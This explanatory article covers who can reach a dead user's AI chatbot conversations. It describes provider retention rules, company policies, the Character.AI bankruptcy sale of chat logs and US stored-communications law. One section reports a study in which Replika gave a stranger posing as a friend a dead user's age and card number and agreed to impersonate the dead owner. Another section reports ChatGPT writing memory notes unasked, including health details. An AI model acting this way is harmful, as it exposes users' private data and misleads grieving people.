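# Access by next of kin to a dead user's AI chatbot conversations

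## What does a chatbot account hold when its user dies, and who might want it?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, run by the American company OpenAI, answer questions in ordinary language, and the company stores the conversations. The text remains stored when a user dies. For some people it will be the most detailed record of their last months, and families, litigants, coroners and researchers have all tried to obtain such records. Company rules and several branches of law, most of them older than chatbots, determine who may read, copy or erase them.

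Suppose a man of thirty-four dies suddenly, and nobody can find a will. His sister has his phone but not the passcode. She knows that he talked to ChatGPT every day, and she wants to know what was on his mind. Their parents mainly want the monthly charge to stop, and their mother would prefer that nobody read anything.

### What the account holds

The sister may not need her brother's locked phone to read his conversations. OpenAI stores them on its own systems and those of its contractors, in the United States and elsewhere, and the app displays them. Wiping the phone would leave them intact. A laptop on which he had stayed signed in would show most of them.

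A chat log is the stored text of a user's conversations with a chatbot, including the chatbot's replies. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot and stores the log, known in US estate statutes as the "custodian". According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (24 August 2026 version), the company also collects uploaded files, images, audio and video, the user's name, date of birth and payment history, the dates and times of use, and the device's type and rough location. If the user connected their phone's address book, OpenAI has their contacts too. If the user linked an outside service such as Gmail, Google Drive or Calendar, OpenAI keeps whatever a conversation drew from it for as long as that conversation exists, even after the user unlinks the service, so a chat log can contain other people's emails.

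Chatbot memory is a separate set of notes or summaries about the user, which the system writes from past chats and uses in later ones. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 such notes in histories donated by ChatGPT users. Judging by a search for words like "remember" and "store", only 4% followed a request to remember something, and ChatGPT wrote the other 96% unasked. An AI model classified 52% of the notes as containing psychological information. Health details appeared in the memory of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to store such details unless the user asked.

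Most of the notes (84%) were based directly on what the user had said, but some were not. In a case retold in Yildirim (2026), *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You*, a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same process produces notes about fears and intentions, and a relative who reads them is reading the software's inferences rather than the dead person's words. Since June 2026, a newer version of the feature has kept rewriting a general profile of the user, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary on screen may omit details the system can still use.

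### How a chat log differs from an inbox

An email usually has a human sender and a human recipient, and each has a copy. If a sister cannot open her dead brother's email account, his friends can still show her what he wrote to them. A chatbot conversation has only one human party, so unless the brother exported or shared it, only the provider has a full copy. The people he wrote about, who may include his sister, probably do not know that they appear in it.

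Chat logs can also be long. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, an average of about 244 each. They describe the setting as private and one-on-one, with no peers, moderators or clinicians present. Even among participants with moderate or worse symptoms of depression, only 5.7% of conversations concerned mental health, compared with 3.1% among the rest. Anyone who opens a log looking for an explanation will therefore have to read through a lot of routine material, such as email drafts and debugging.

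Ordinary conversations also contain personal details. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to label 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and it identified personal information in 34.5% of them. Of those, a quarter concerned work and education, nearly a fifth habits and lifestyle, and 11.6% mood or state of mind. Just under 2% of the messages with personal information, about 8,000, contained account credentials, which anyone settling an estate might want. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which uses a different set of donated histories, reports personal data in 35% of conversations and in 51% of those about health. Participants in both studies agreed to share their histories with researchers, and people with the most to hide presumably did not, so these figures may be too low.

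Other records can reveal some things about a person better than a chat log does. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of their Indian participants. Their model guessed age, education and voting preference best from the chat log, but it did better on gender, religion and income from searches. The chat log differs in form because it holds whole paragraphs in which the person explains a problem, followed by the chatbot's advice. Lorrie Cranor, who directs a security and privacy institute at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yildirim that people confide in chatbots much as they confide in a stranger on a plane, except that the chatbot records what they say.

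### How long the records last

Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the basic rule for personal accounts in late 2026 is that a saved chat stays until the user deletes it. The rule does not depend on whether the user is alive.

| Record | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved and archived chats | Until someone deletes them |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary chats (a mode that leaves nothing in the visible history) | Up to 30 days |
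| Saved memories | Until someone deletes them, even if the original chat is gone |
| Files saved to the account's library | Until someone deletes them, separately from the chat |
| Chats of a person removed from a Business workspace | Indefinitely |
| Chats of a person removed from an Enterprise or Edu workspace | As long as the organization's own policy provides |

The 30-day limits have exceptions. OpenAI may keep data longer for security or legal reasons, and it does not remove chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. In 2025, in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep even the chats that its users deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), that duty ended on 26 September 2025, but in October the company still held some data from April to September of that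 year, which only a small legal and security team could access. A chat deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore have been kept for more than 30 days, and perhaps until after its user died. OpenAI does not restore deleted chats for anyone, so this would not ordinarily help a family.

The greater danger to a log after a death is accidental loss. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe from 1 January 2026, allow the company to close an unpaid account after more than a year without activity. The company promises advance notice, but presumably to an inbox that nobody reads. Paid accounts are exempt, but a dead person's account may lose this exemption once the bank stops their card, because OpenAI can downgrade an account when a payment fails.

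The parents want the charge to stop. Deleting the account cancels a subscription that OpenAI bills directly, but it also erases the data within 30 days, apart from a limited set that the law requires or allows the company to keep. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* states that nobody can reactivate a deleted account. Cancelling only the subscription would leave the log in place. A family that disagrees about reading the log, as this one does, would do well to cancel the subscription and leave the account otherwise untouched.

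Workplace accounts follow different rules because the employer controls them. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* of 13 November 2026, administrators of an Enterprise workspace may be able to read, share and remove what employees typed. After an employer removes a dead employee from the workspace, the chats remain for a time. The last two rows of the table give the periods, taken from OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. Relatives have to deal with the employer, since neither Business nor Enterprise users can export their own chats. Similarly, in an organization's account with Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, the primary owner exports everybody's data.

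### Who might want it

The sister is next of kin, one of her brother's closest living relatives, but that gives her no legal authority over his estate. The personal representative has that authority. This is the executor named in the will or, if there is no will, an administrator appointed by a court. *Beyond the Grave*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, describes the job as managing the dead person's legal affairs and administering the estate. The sister or her parents could apply for it, but until a court appoints one of them, nobody has authority to act for the estate.

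The distinction matters legally in the United States. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), or RUFADAA, is a model law on digital property that most states have enacted. It covers fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for someone else, including personal representatives. The drafters state that it does not cover relatives and friends who are not fiduciaries.

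A legacy contact is a person the user names in an account's settings to deal with the account after death, and can as easily be a friend as a brother or sister. At Apple, for instance, the contact presents the death certificate and an access key that the user generated while alive. Apple cannot replace a lost key. One person may be next of kin, personal representative and legacy contact, or three people may hold these positions and want different things.

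Many people outside the family also have an interest in the conversations. An unmarried partner may have been closer to the user than any relative. A business partner may need a draft contract. If the family sues over the death, both sides will want the log as evidence, and a coroner may want it even if nobody sues. Researchers would like logs from many users and care little who those users were. Someone the user wrote about in anger may want the text deleted.

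The estate may also have a property interest. Under OpenAI's terms, the user keeps ownership of what they typed and, as between the user and the company, owns the replies. The same terms void any attempt by a user to transfer rights under the agreement. The heirs therefore have a case for inheriting the text, as they would a diary, but a much weaker case for inheriting the account.

### Four ways in

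Someone who wants the log can try the dead person's device or password, ask the provider, rely on estate law, or go through a court or public official.

OpenAI can open a dead user's conversations, and it lets a limited number of authorized staff and contractors see user content for purposes that include support and legal matters. Apple, by contrast, cannot decrypt some of the data its customers store. Whether relatives can get a copy from OpenAI therefore depends on whether the company permits it, and its ordinary export tool is only for the user. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* requires the person asking to be signed in or to control the email address or phone number on the account. The copy can take seven days to arrive, and the download link for an export from the settings menu expires after 24 hours. A family that cancels the dead person's phone line in the first week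 can lose this way of getting a copy. OpenAI's published guidance on a user's death deals with recurring charges and deletion requests.

Estate law helps a personal representative seek access, in most US states through the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA). A court can order disclosure in a lawsuit, and coroners and police have their own powers to obtain records. In the United States, a provider may respond to any of them by citing the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 federal law that limits when providers may disclose the contents of stored communications.

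### Using the dead person's own password

Most families will first think of using the dead person's phone or password, but this can fail for technical reasons. Apple cannot remove an iPhone's passcode without erasing the phone. A password in a notebook may not be enough either, because OpenAI lets users protect an account with a passkey, a credential stored on a device or hardware key and unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Erasing the phone might destroy the passkey. Even an unlocked phone may not show every conversation. In August 2026 Android Authority found code in the ChatGPT app for locked chats, which stay out of the history and search results until the user enters a PIN or fingerprint, and OpenAI's help pages now describe them as a working feature.

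Logging in also breaks OpenAI's terms, which forbid users to share their credentials or make the account available to anyone else. Its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. Computer-misuse law is the more serious worry. The law firm Faegre Drinker warns on its website that an executor who opens a dead person's email with the password may face civil and criminal liability, and it names the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act among the obstacles.

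Section 15 of RUFADAA treats a personal representative acting within the scope of the job as an authorized user under state computer-access laws, and lets them open the dead person's phone or laptop and read what is stored there. However, the Uniform Law Commission cautions that federal courts may not treat the provision as decisive, and a representative is not allowed to impersonate the user. A provider may also refuse a formal request for data if it learns that someone has lawfully entered the account since the request arrived, so a representative who writes to OpenAI and then logs in could weaken the request. Section 15 does not cover the sister, because she has not been appointed. The law gives her no clear permission, however likely or unlikely anyone is to take legal action against a grieving relative.

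Signing in to a dead person's account can also alter the record, whether the visitor is an executor or a sister. ChatGPT saves whatever the visitor types in an ordinary chat under the dead person's name, and if memory is on, it may revise its notes about him. A woman who asks the chatbot what her brother was worried about adds a conversation to his log in which her words appear as his. If the log later becomes evidence, someone will have to separate her messages from his.

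## What do companies let survivors do now?

A family that doesn't want to use the dead user's password can write to the company instead. OpenAI will consider requests to stop charges and delete the account, but it has published no procedure for relatives to get a copy of the conversations. Google, Apple and other firms with older services let users choose someone to receive their data after they die. The firms designed these tools for email, photos and documents, and it is often unclear whether they cover AI chats.

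### OpenAI

In December 2025 the news site Ars Technica found no policy on dead users in OpenAI's public pages, according to an essay on the personal blog veda.ng. On 6 June 2026 OpenAI's page *How to delete your account* still covered lost logins but not death. By 25 November OpenAI had rewritten the page to include a short passage headed "Recurring charges after an account holder's death".

How a family cancels a dead person's subscription depends on who bills for it. Someone who already manages the dead person's Apple or Google account can cancel a subscription there, and a family without that access has to ask Apple or Google for help. OpenAI handles charges it billed directly, charges nobody can trace, and subscriptions Google Play refuses to cancel. Relatives can write to OpenAI Support without access to the dead person's email, but the ordinary online deletion form works only for someone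 who can verify the account's email address or phone number.

Relatives can also ask Support to delete the account, and OpenAI reviews that request separately from the charge. Deleting a ChatGPT account does not cancel a subscription that Apple bills, so parents who asked for deletion before cancelling the subscription could lose the chat log and keep paying. If the son had advertised through OpenAI under the same email address, his campaigns might also keep running and costing money after the account was deleted.

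OpenAI has not published who may ask for deletion, what proof it wants or what it does when relatives disagree. Support staff may well ask for a death certificate, but nothing in the published text would stop the mother from asking OpenAI to erase everything without telling her daughter. If the company agreed, nobody could get the log back. The daughter's best protection would be to write first, explain that the family disagrees and ask OpenAI to keep the data. This is a preservation request, a demand that a provider keep data it would otherwise delete, made before anyone has a right to see it. A letter from a sister with no legal authority may not bind the company, but OpenAI would know about the dispute before it decided.

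A company may prefer deleting a log to handing it over because deletion exposes nobody's secrets and avoids the question of whether US law on stored messages permits disclosure. But deletion is permanent, and it would destroy evidence in any lawsuit along with any value the text had to the estate. The person requesting it may also be someone the log shows in a bad light. OpenAI has been reluctant to disclose chats. According to veda.ng, it refused to give the estate of Suzanne Adams the full chat history of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed her and then himself.

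A post on OpenAI's user forum, *In-Memoriam / Legacy Draft Access for Deceased Users*, proposes a feature narrower than full access. It would release material the user had chosen, such as a personal archive or a statement of values, to named people after a confirmed death. The sister would receive only what her brother had picked out for her. That might not tell her what was on his mind, but he would have had some say in what she saw.

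### Trusted Contact

ChatGPT's settings let a user choose someone to be alerted if the user is in crisis. This is easily confused with a legacy contact, but the feature is for living users. OpenAI announced it on 7 May 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. An adult with a personal account may invite one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

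The message to a trusted contact gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and encourages the contact to check in. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the contact will not see the user's chats or transcripts, and OpenAI describes no role for the contact after a death. Naming a relative as a trusted contact therefore does not let them inherit the user's conversations.

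If the feature had sent her an alert, she would still know that her brother had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, and roughly when, but she could not read what he wrote. She could conclude much less from the lack of an alert, because he might never have switched the feature on, or the monitoring might have missed the conversation. OpenAI warns that no system is perfect and that an alert may not reflect what the person is going through.

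### Anthropic, Character.AI and xAI

Anthropic has published less on this than OpenAI. According to veda.ng, estate-planning guides that checked Anthropic's public documents in June 2026 found no procedure for bereaved families, no way to transfer an account and no memorial setting. Its consumer terms treat a Claude account as a licence, which makes it harder to argue that the account passes to the heirs. In May 2025, Anthropic's help section *Privacy Settings & Controls* listed six articles, on subjects such as exporting data and deleting accounts, and none concerned a death.

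Anthropic accepts requests from users about their own data. According to the version of its privacy policy recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, it may ask for information "sufficient to confirm your identity", such as an email address or billing details. A sister with her brother's bank statements could perhaps supply the billing details. But Anthropic uses the check to confirm that the person asking is the account holder, so she could pass it only by pretending to be him.

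Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters and imitations of real people, also offered survivors little. In its notice of 12 October, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced that it was bankrupt and up for sale. It reminded users that they could delete their accounts or export their data through the app or website, but offered relatives no separate procedure.

Families have had more success complaining about chatbots that imitate the dead. Someone used the name and likeness of Jennifer Crecente, a young woman who had been murdered, to make a Character.AI chatbot that anyone could talk to. After a public outcry, the company acknowledged that this broke its rules, as van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) recount in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, a study from the University of California, Irvine. A request for a private log is different because the family has no public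 page to point to, and the company would have to disclose something rather than take it down.

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and also owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. X deactivates a dead user's account once a verified relative or the estate sends documents, but it does not open the contents to them, according to the summary of company rules that van Kempen and colleagues compiled in 2025. That procedure deals with the X account. Relatives who care about Grok conversations should ask xAI about them separately, and should not take the closing of an X account as proof that the Grok log has gone.

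### What two chatbots told people who reported a death

A relative may also ask the chatbot. Van Kempen and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT and with Replika, a companion app that grew out of a bot its founder built from a dead friend's messages. They set up an account on each service for each of three people, six in all. They gave every account an invented name, age, country, hobbies and mock credit card number, then waited a day so that the chatbot would have something to remember.

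They then asked six questions. In the first three, they posed as the living owner of the account and asked whether the service would delete the chats after the owner's death, how it would verify the death, and whether it could transfer the account to the owner's children. In the other three, they claimed to be a friend of an owner who had died. The friend asked the chatbot to delete the history and memory because the owner had wanted this, then to reveal the owner's age and credit card number, and then to pretend to be the owner "so I will feel better".

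ChatGPT consistently referred requests for transfers or for deletion after a death to OpenAI. It refused to reveal the personal details or play the dead person, but it indicated that someone with access to the account could have the history or memory deleted on request, without any check that the owner had died. Replika said it had no automatic deletion and no reliable way to verify a death, and it also referred formal requests to the company's support staff. But it disclosed the personal and financial details to the supposed friend and agreed to impersonate the dead owner.

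The authors call these findings preliminary, and six accounts on 2025 versions of two products cannot show how either behaves now. A chatbot's description of its developer's procedures is also weak evidence of what they are. ChatGPT was referring people to OpenAI, which had no published policy on death in December 2025, according to Ars Technica's reading.

The "friend" in the test was already signed in, and could have scrolled back through the chats to read the card number or deleted the history by hand. ChatGPT's refusal therefore protected the information less than it might seem, and its agreement to delete added little to what the settings menu allowed. Replika's disclosures did make things easier for an intruder, who could ask one question instead of searching months of messages. A visitor could not have produced the impersonation alone. Replika spoke as a dead person at a stranger's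 request, with no evidence that the dead person had agreed.

### Do the older tools reach AI chats?

Google's Inactive Account Manager is the most flexible of the tools that predate chatbots. According to veda.ng, the user sets a waiting period in months, names up to ten people and chooses which products' data each may download, such as Gmail, Drive, Photos and YouTube. Google uses sign-ins, account activity, use of Gmail on a phone and check-ins by Android devices to judge whether the user is still active, and it tries to warn the user before releasing anything. A phone that the family keeps charged may therefore keep checking in and delay the release.

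Google's chatbot, Gemini, runs inside the same Google account, but Google's public help pages do not list Gemini's memory among the products a user can share. Anything the user copied from Gemini into a Drive document would go to whoever receives the Drive files. The downloads could also help with other providers, since the dead man's Gmail may contain receipts that show who bills for ChatGPT. They would not help the sister export his ChatGPT history, because she would need to receive new messages at his address, and the downloads contain only old mail.

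Families of users who never set up the tool can still apply to Google. According to van Kempen and colleagues, who cite a Google page from 2024, the company accepts requests from close relatives and authorized representatives to close the account, transfer money held in it or obtain data. Google does not give out passwords. A relative who wants Gemini conversations would be wise to name them in the request, because someone who asks for "data from the account" could easily receive only mail and photographs.

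Apple's Legacy Contact requires the access key and death certificate described earlier. Once Apple approves a request, the contact can obtain photos, messages, notes, files, device backups, health data, voice memos and Safari bookmarks, but not the passwords, passkeys and payment cards in iCloud Keychain. The original Apple account then stops working, and Apple reportedly deletes it after three years. Without the brother's password or passkey, the contact cannot sign in to ChatGPT, but could read any chats he had exported and saved among his iCloud files. Saving an export this way is probably the surest method available for leaving a chat log to a chosen person, though the user would have to repeat it from time to time to include newer conversations.

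Facebook's legacy contact manages a dead user's memorial page. The contact can pin a post, change the profile photo, accept friend requests, ask Facebook to delete the account and, if the user allowed it, download shared content. The contact cannot log in or read private messages. Conversations with Meta AI, the assistant in the apps of Facebook's parent company, look much more like private messages than posts, so the legacy contact presumably cannot read them either.

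Accounts of Microsoft's practice differ. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft support page that requires a court order or subpoena for access to a dead person's data in Outlook or OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. The blog veda.ng describes an older route in which next of kin send a death certificate and wait for a decision. The support page is the better authority, so a family should expect to need a court order or subpoena. The blog also describes a newer OneDrive tool that lets a user invite a trusted contact and share a code. After a 72-hour wait, the contact can read the files but not change them. The blog's description of the tool does not mention the memory kept by Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

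The table gives each rule with the year, and where possible the month, in which it was known to apply. The entries for Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and X come from van Kempen and colleagues and from veda.ng. These companies change their help pages often, so a family should check the current version before acting.

| Service | Who can act | Proof | Can they read AI chats? | Can they delete? | As of |
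|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Survivors, by writing to Support | None published | No published way | May ask; OpenAI reviews the request | November 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | The user | User's own identity, for example by email address or billing details | No published way for survivors | No published way for survivors | June 2026 |
| Character.AI | The user, in the app or on the website | Login | Only by signing in | Only by signing in | October 2026 |
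| Replika | Support staff, according to the chatbot | No reliable check, according to the chatbot | No formal route described; the chatbot revealed details to someone signed in | Referred to Support | 2025 |
| X (owned by xAI) | Verified relative or the estate | Documents | No access to X account contents; Grok uncertain | X account deactivated; Grok uncertain | 2025 |
| Google | Up to ten people the user named; otherwise a close relative or authorized representative | The user's advance choice; otherwise a request Google accepts as valid | Uncertain; help pages do not list Gemini's memory | Relatives may ask Google to delete the account | 2024–2026 |
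| Apple Legacy Contact | Person the user named | Access key and death certificate | Only copies saved in the Apple account | Apple reportedly deletes the account after three years | 2026 |
| Facebook legacy contact | Person the user named | Request to memorialize the account | Presumably not; private messages stay closed | May ask | 2024–2026 |
| Microsoft | Holder of a court order; for OneDrive, a contact the user invited | Court order or subpoena; for OneDrive, a code | Uncertain with a court order; not through the OneDrive tool | Not through the OneDrive tool | 2024–2026 |

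### If nobody asks

Many families will never contact a chatbot provider, if only because they do not know the account exists. The dead user's ChatGPT conversations then stay in storage unless OpenAI closes the account under the inactivity rule described earlier. Google may delete an account that has been idle for at least two years.

In the meantime, OpenAI may train its models on what people type into personal accounts unless they have opted out. Its European privacy policy of June 2026 contains no exception for users who have died. Relatives may eventually persuade OpenAI to delete the account, but deletion does not undo whatever a model has already learned from the conversations. Van Kempen and colleagues found in 2025 that Replika also trained its models on users' messages.

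The same European policy also allows OpenAI to transfer personal data, including chat logs, to a successor in a reorganization or bankruptcy, and to share it with the other parties during negotiations. Companies commonly reserve this right, and Character.AI began to exercise it in the autumn of 2026.

### The sale of Character.AI's chat logs

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. In a notice that day, the company wrote that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running and would otherwise wind it down.

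The dispute over users' data began almost at once. The US Trustee (the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies), 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell and on what terms. Character.AI answered that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest by the volunteer news project anoni.net.

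The states had also set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. The standard contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, in the trade publication PPC Land).

On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain debts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's promises in the signed contract about user consent, age checks and dealings with regulators expired when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for afterwards. The contract also required a court order letting the data move without fresh consent and shielding the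 buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia then asked the court to reject the terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The histories were linked to IP addresses and to risk scores that the company had given users it flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and physicians. The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could sell it on. They also pointed out that Character.AI had told users it did not sell personal information for money.

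Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in a remark reprinted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. The case so far only partly supports her description, since two terms changed after officials objected. The company had tried to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The company also removed the accounts of under-18s from the sale.

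Character.AI announced that exclusion on 2 December, along with the auction result, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In a separate $20 million deal, Disney gets a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims. Neither sale is final. The court will hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to close by the end of the month.

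Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says user information moves with the platform so that existing users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. That may well be the buyer's plan, though the November contract did not require the buyer to stick to any plan. The explanation also makes no sense for users who have died, and there must be many of them among the 21 million accounts.

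From 12 October, living users had some weeks to export their conversations, delete their accounts or do both. A dead user's relatives could do so only if they could sign in. If the sale goes through on the terms the states attacked, the buyer will have no contractual duty to honour a family's later deletion request. The mother in the example might have preferred that the platform be wound down, if the company then destroyed the data. The sister would have more reason to want a sale, since the log would at least still exist.

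The company has promised not to transfer the accounts of "under-18 users", but this may not protect teenagers who have died. It presumably works out ages from the dates of birth on file, so a boy who died at seventeen in 2024 would be counted as nineteen, and his conversations could go to the buyer with those of the adults. The attorneys general had asked for a wider exclusion that would protect his chats. In the filing quoted by Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, they argued that state law bars the sale of anything users wrote in chats while they were minors.

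## Does US law on stored messages stop a provider from releasing chatbot logs?

A provider that does not want to release a dead user's chats can cite the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars companies that carry or store other people's messages from disclosing the contents. For a dead person's email, the law is fairly clear, at least in Massachusetts. The company may give the messages to a personal representative who consents on the user's behalf, but the Act does not require it to.

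Whether the Act covers chatbot logs is much less certain, and no published ruling appears to have decided the question. If the Act does not cover them, it does not stop a provider from releasing them to anyone, whether family or stranger.

### What the Act forbids

Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code (*Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2010) bars a company that offers a covered service to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored communications to anyone, unless an exception applies. "Contents" means information about the substance or meaning of a communication. Names, dates and addresses are a separate category of records, which a provider may give to a private person without anyone's consent.

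The Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, and the ban on disclosure applies to messages it holds in "electronic storage", which the Act defines narrowly as temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. A remote computing service offers the public storage or processing on its own computers, as a firm that ran another company's payroll might have done in the 1980s. The ban covers what this kind of service holds on a customer's behalf "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services". Most email companies provide both kinds of service, so courts seldom dwell on the difference, but the word "solely" makes the ban harder to apply to chatbots.

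The exceptions allow a provider to disclose a message's contents to the person it was addressed to, or to that person's agent. A provider may also disclose with the "lawful consent" of the sender or a recipient or, for a remote computing service, of the subscriber. Other exceptions allow disclosures needed to run the service and some disclosures to the authorities, for example in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The exceptions do not list relatives, executors or parties to a civil lawsuit. The sister in the example, who has no court appointment, therefore has no exception of her own.

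If a company knowingly and wrongly discloses a person's messages, that person can sue it for damages and legal fees. The Act contains no penalty for refusing a private person's request, so a company in doubt has good reason to refuse.

### How the Act came to govern the dead

Congress did not discuss dead users in 1986, and families only began to test the Act about twenty years later. Justin Ellsworth, a US Marine, was killed in Iraq in November 2004. His father asked Yahoo for his emails, and Yahoo refused, citing its terms of service. In 2005 a probate judge in Michigan ordered the company to supply the messages. Yahoo did not contest the order and gave the family a disc of his emails. The judge did not rule on whether the Act allowed the disclosure.

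Sahar Daftary died after falling from the twelfth floor of an apartment building in England. The police apparently concluded that it was suicide, but her parents disagreed and believed that her Facebook account would show her state of mind in her last days. In 2012 they asked a federal court in Northern California for a subpoena to obtain the account's records. Facebook objected, and the judge ruled that a civil subpoena cannot compel a provider to produce such records. He added that Facebook was free to decide for itself that the parents could consent for their daughter, and to release the material voluntarily. He did not decide whether they could consent.

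Five years later, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts took up that question in *Marianne Ajemian, coadministrator, & another vs. Yahoo!, Inc* (opinion by Lenk, 2017). John Ajemian died in a bicycle accident in August 2006, leaving no will and no instructions about his Yahoo email. His brother Robert and sister Marianne became his personal representatives. After they obtained a court order, Yahoo gave them the senders, recipients and times of his messages but not the text. They sued in 2009.

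The court rejected the siblings' first argument, that they were John's agents. An agent acts under the control of the person he or she represents, but a probate court had appointed Robert and Marianne and could remove them. The court was more receptive to their argument that they could give lawful consent for John. Yahoo contended that only a living user could consent, and had to do so expressly. Lenk answered that "lawful" means permitted by law, and that the law already lets personal representatives consent for the dead in many matters, such as releasing health records or waiving the confidentiality of conversations with a lawyer or psychotherapist. Where Congress wanted express consent in another statute, it had used those words.

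The court also gave heavy weight to the presumption that Congress does not mean to override traditional state subjects such as probate unless it makes that clear. Yahoo's reading of the statute would have made stored messages a kind of property that no executor could collect. The court found no sign that Congress had intended this when it passed the statute in 1986, before the web existed.

The siblings won only a ruling that the Act did not forbid Yahoo to release the emails. Lenk stated that the Act did not require Yahoo to release them either. Yahoo also argued that its terms of service allowed it to close the account and discard everything in it. The parties disputed whether John had ever agreed to those terms, and the court sent that issue back to the probate judge. Chief Justice Gants would have ordered disclosure at once. He argued that the terms could not entitle Yahoo to withhold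 messages it still held, and that more litigation would cost Yahoo almost nothing while depleting the estate.

Mahony (2019), in *Postmortem Email Privacy*, a note for the law firm Holland & Knight, thought the terms would probably not protect Yahoo. Yahoo's corporate successor, Oath Holdings (2018), petitioned the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case. The earlier decision therefore binds only one state's courts. A few months earlier, a federal court in Pennsylvania had a case involving an executor's consent, but found that it could decide the dispute without ruling on that issue.

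If a court appointed the sister as administrator, she would be in almost the same legal position as Marianne Ajemian. In most states, though, RUFADAA now sets a stricter test for when a personal representative may see contents, and that test depends on what the user chose.

### Can "may" become "must"?

The Act never requires a provider to release anything to a private person, but other laws may once an exception applies. The Daftary judge treated disclosure as Facebook's choice. In 2014 a California appeals court took a different view in Negro v. Superior Court, a dispute over a living man's Gmail account. It held that when a user has consented, the Act no longer protects the provider from an otherwise enforceable subpoena, which leaves the provider in the same position as anyone else who holds evidence.

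Providers prefer the Daftary view. Pell and Salgado are among the Act's firmest defenders (*Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, 2024), and Salgado ran Google's dealings with law enforcement for thirteen years. Their later paper, *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), proposes that Congress amend the law to clarify that key exceptions permit disclosure without requiring it, which suggests that not every court reads the exceptions that way.

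### Is a prompt a communication?

All these cases concerned messages between people. A chat log has only one human author, so a court would first have to decide whether typing to a chatbot counts as communicating.

A 2014 federal appeals court decision gives some support to the view that the law does not cover chatbot logs. In that privacy case, about the games company Zynga, the court described the contents of a communication as "a person's intended message to another". The brother's question about his chest pains was not addressed to another person, so on a strict reading it resembles a note to himself.

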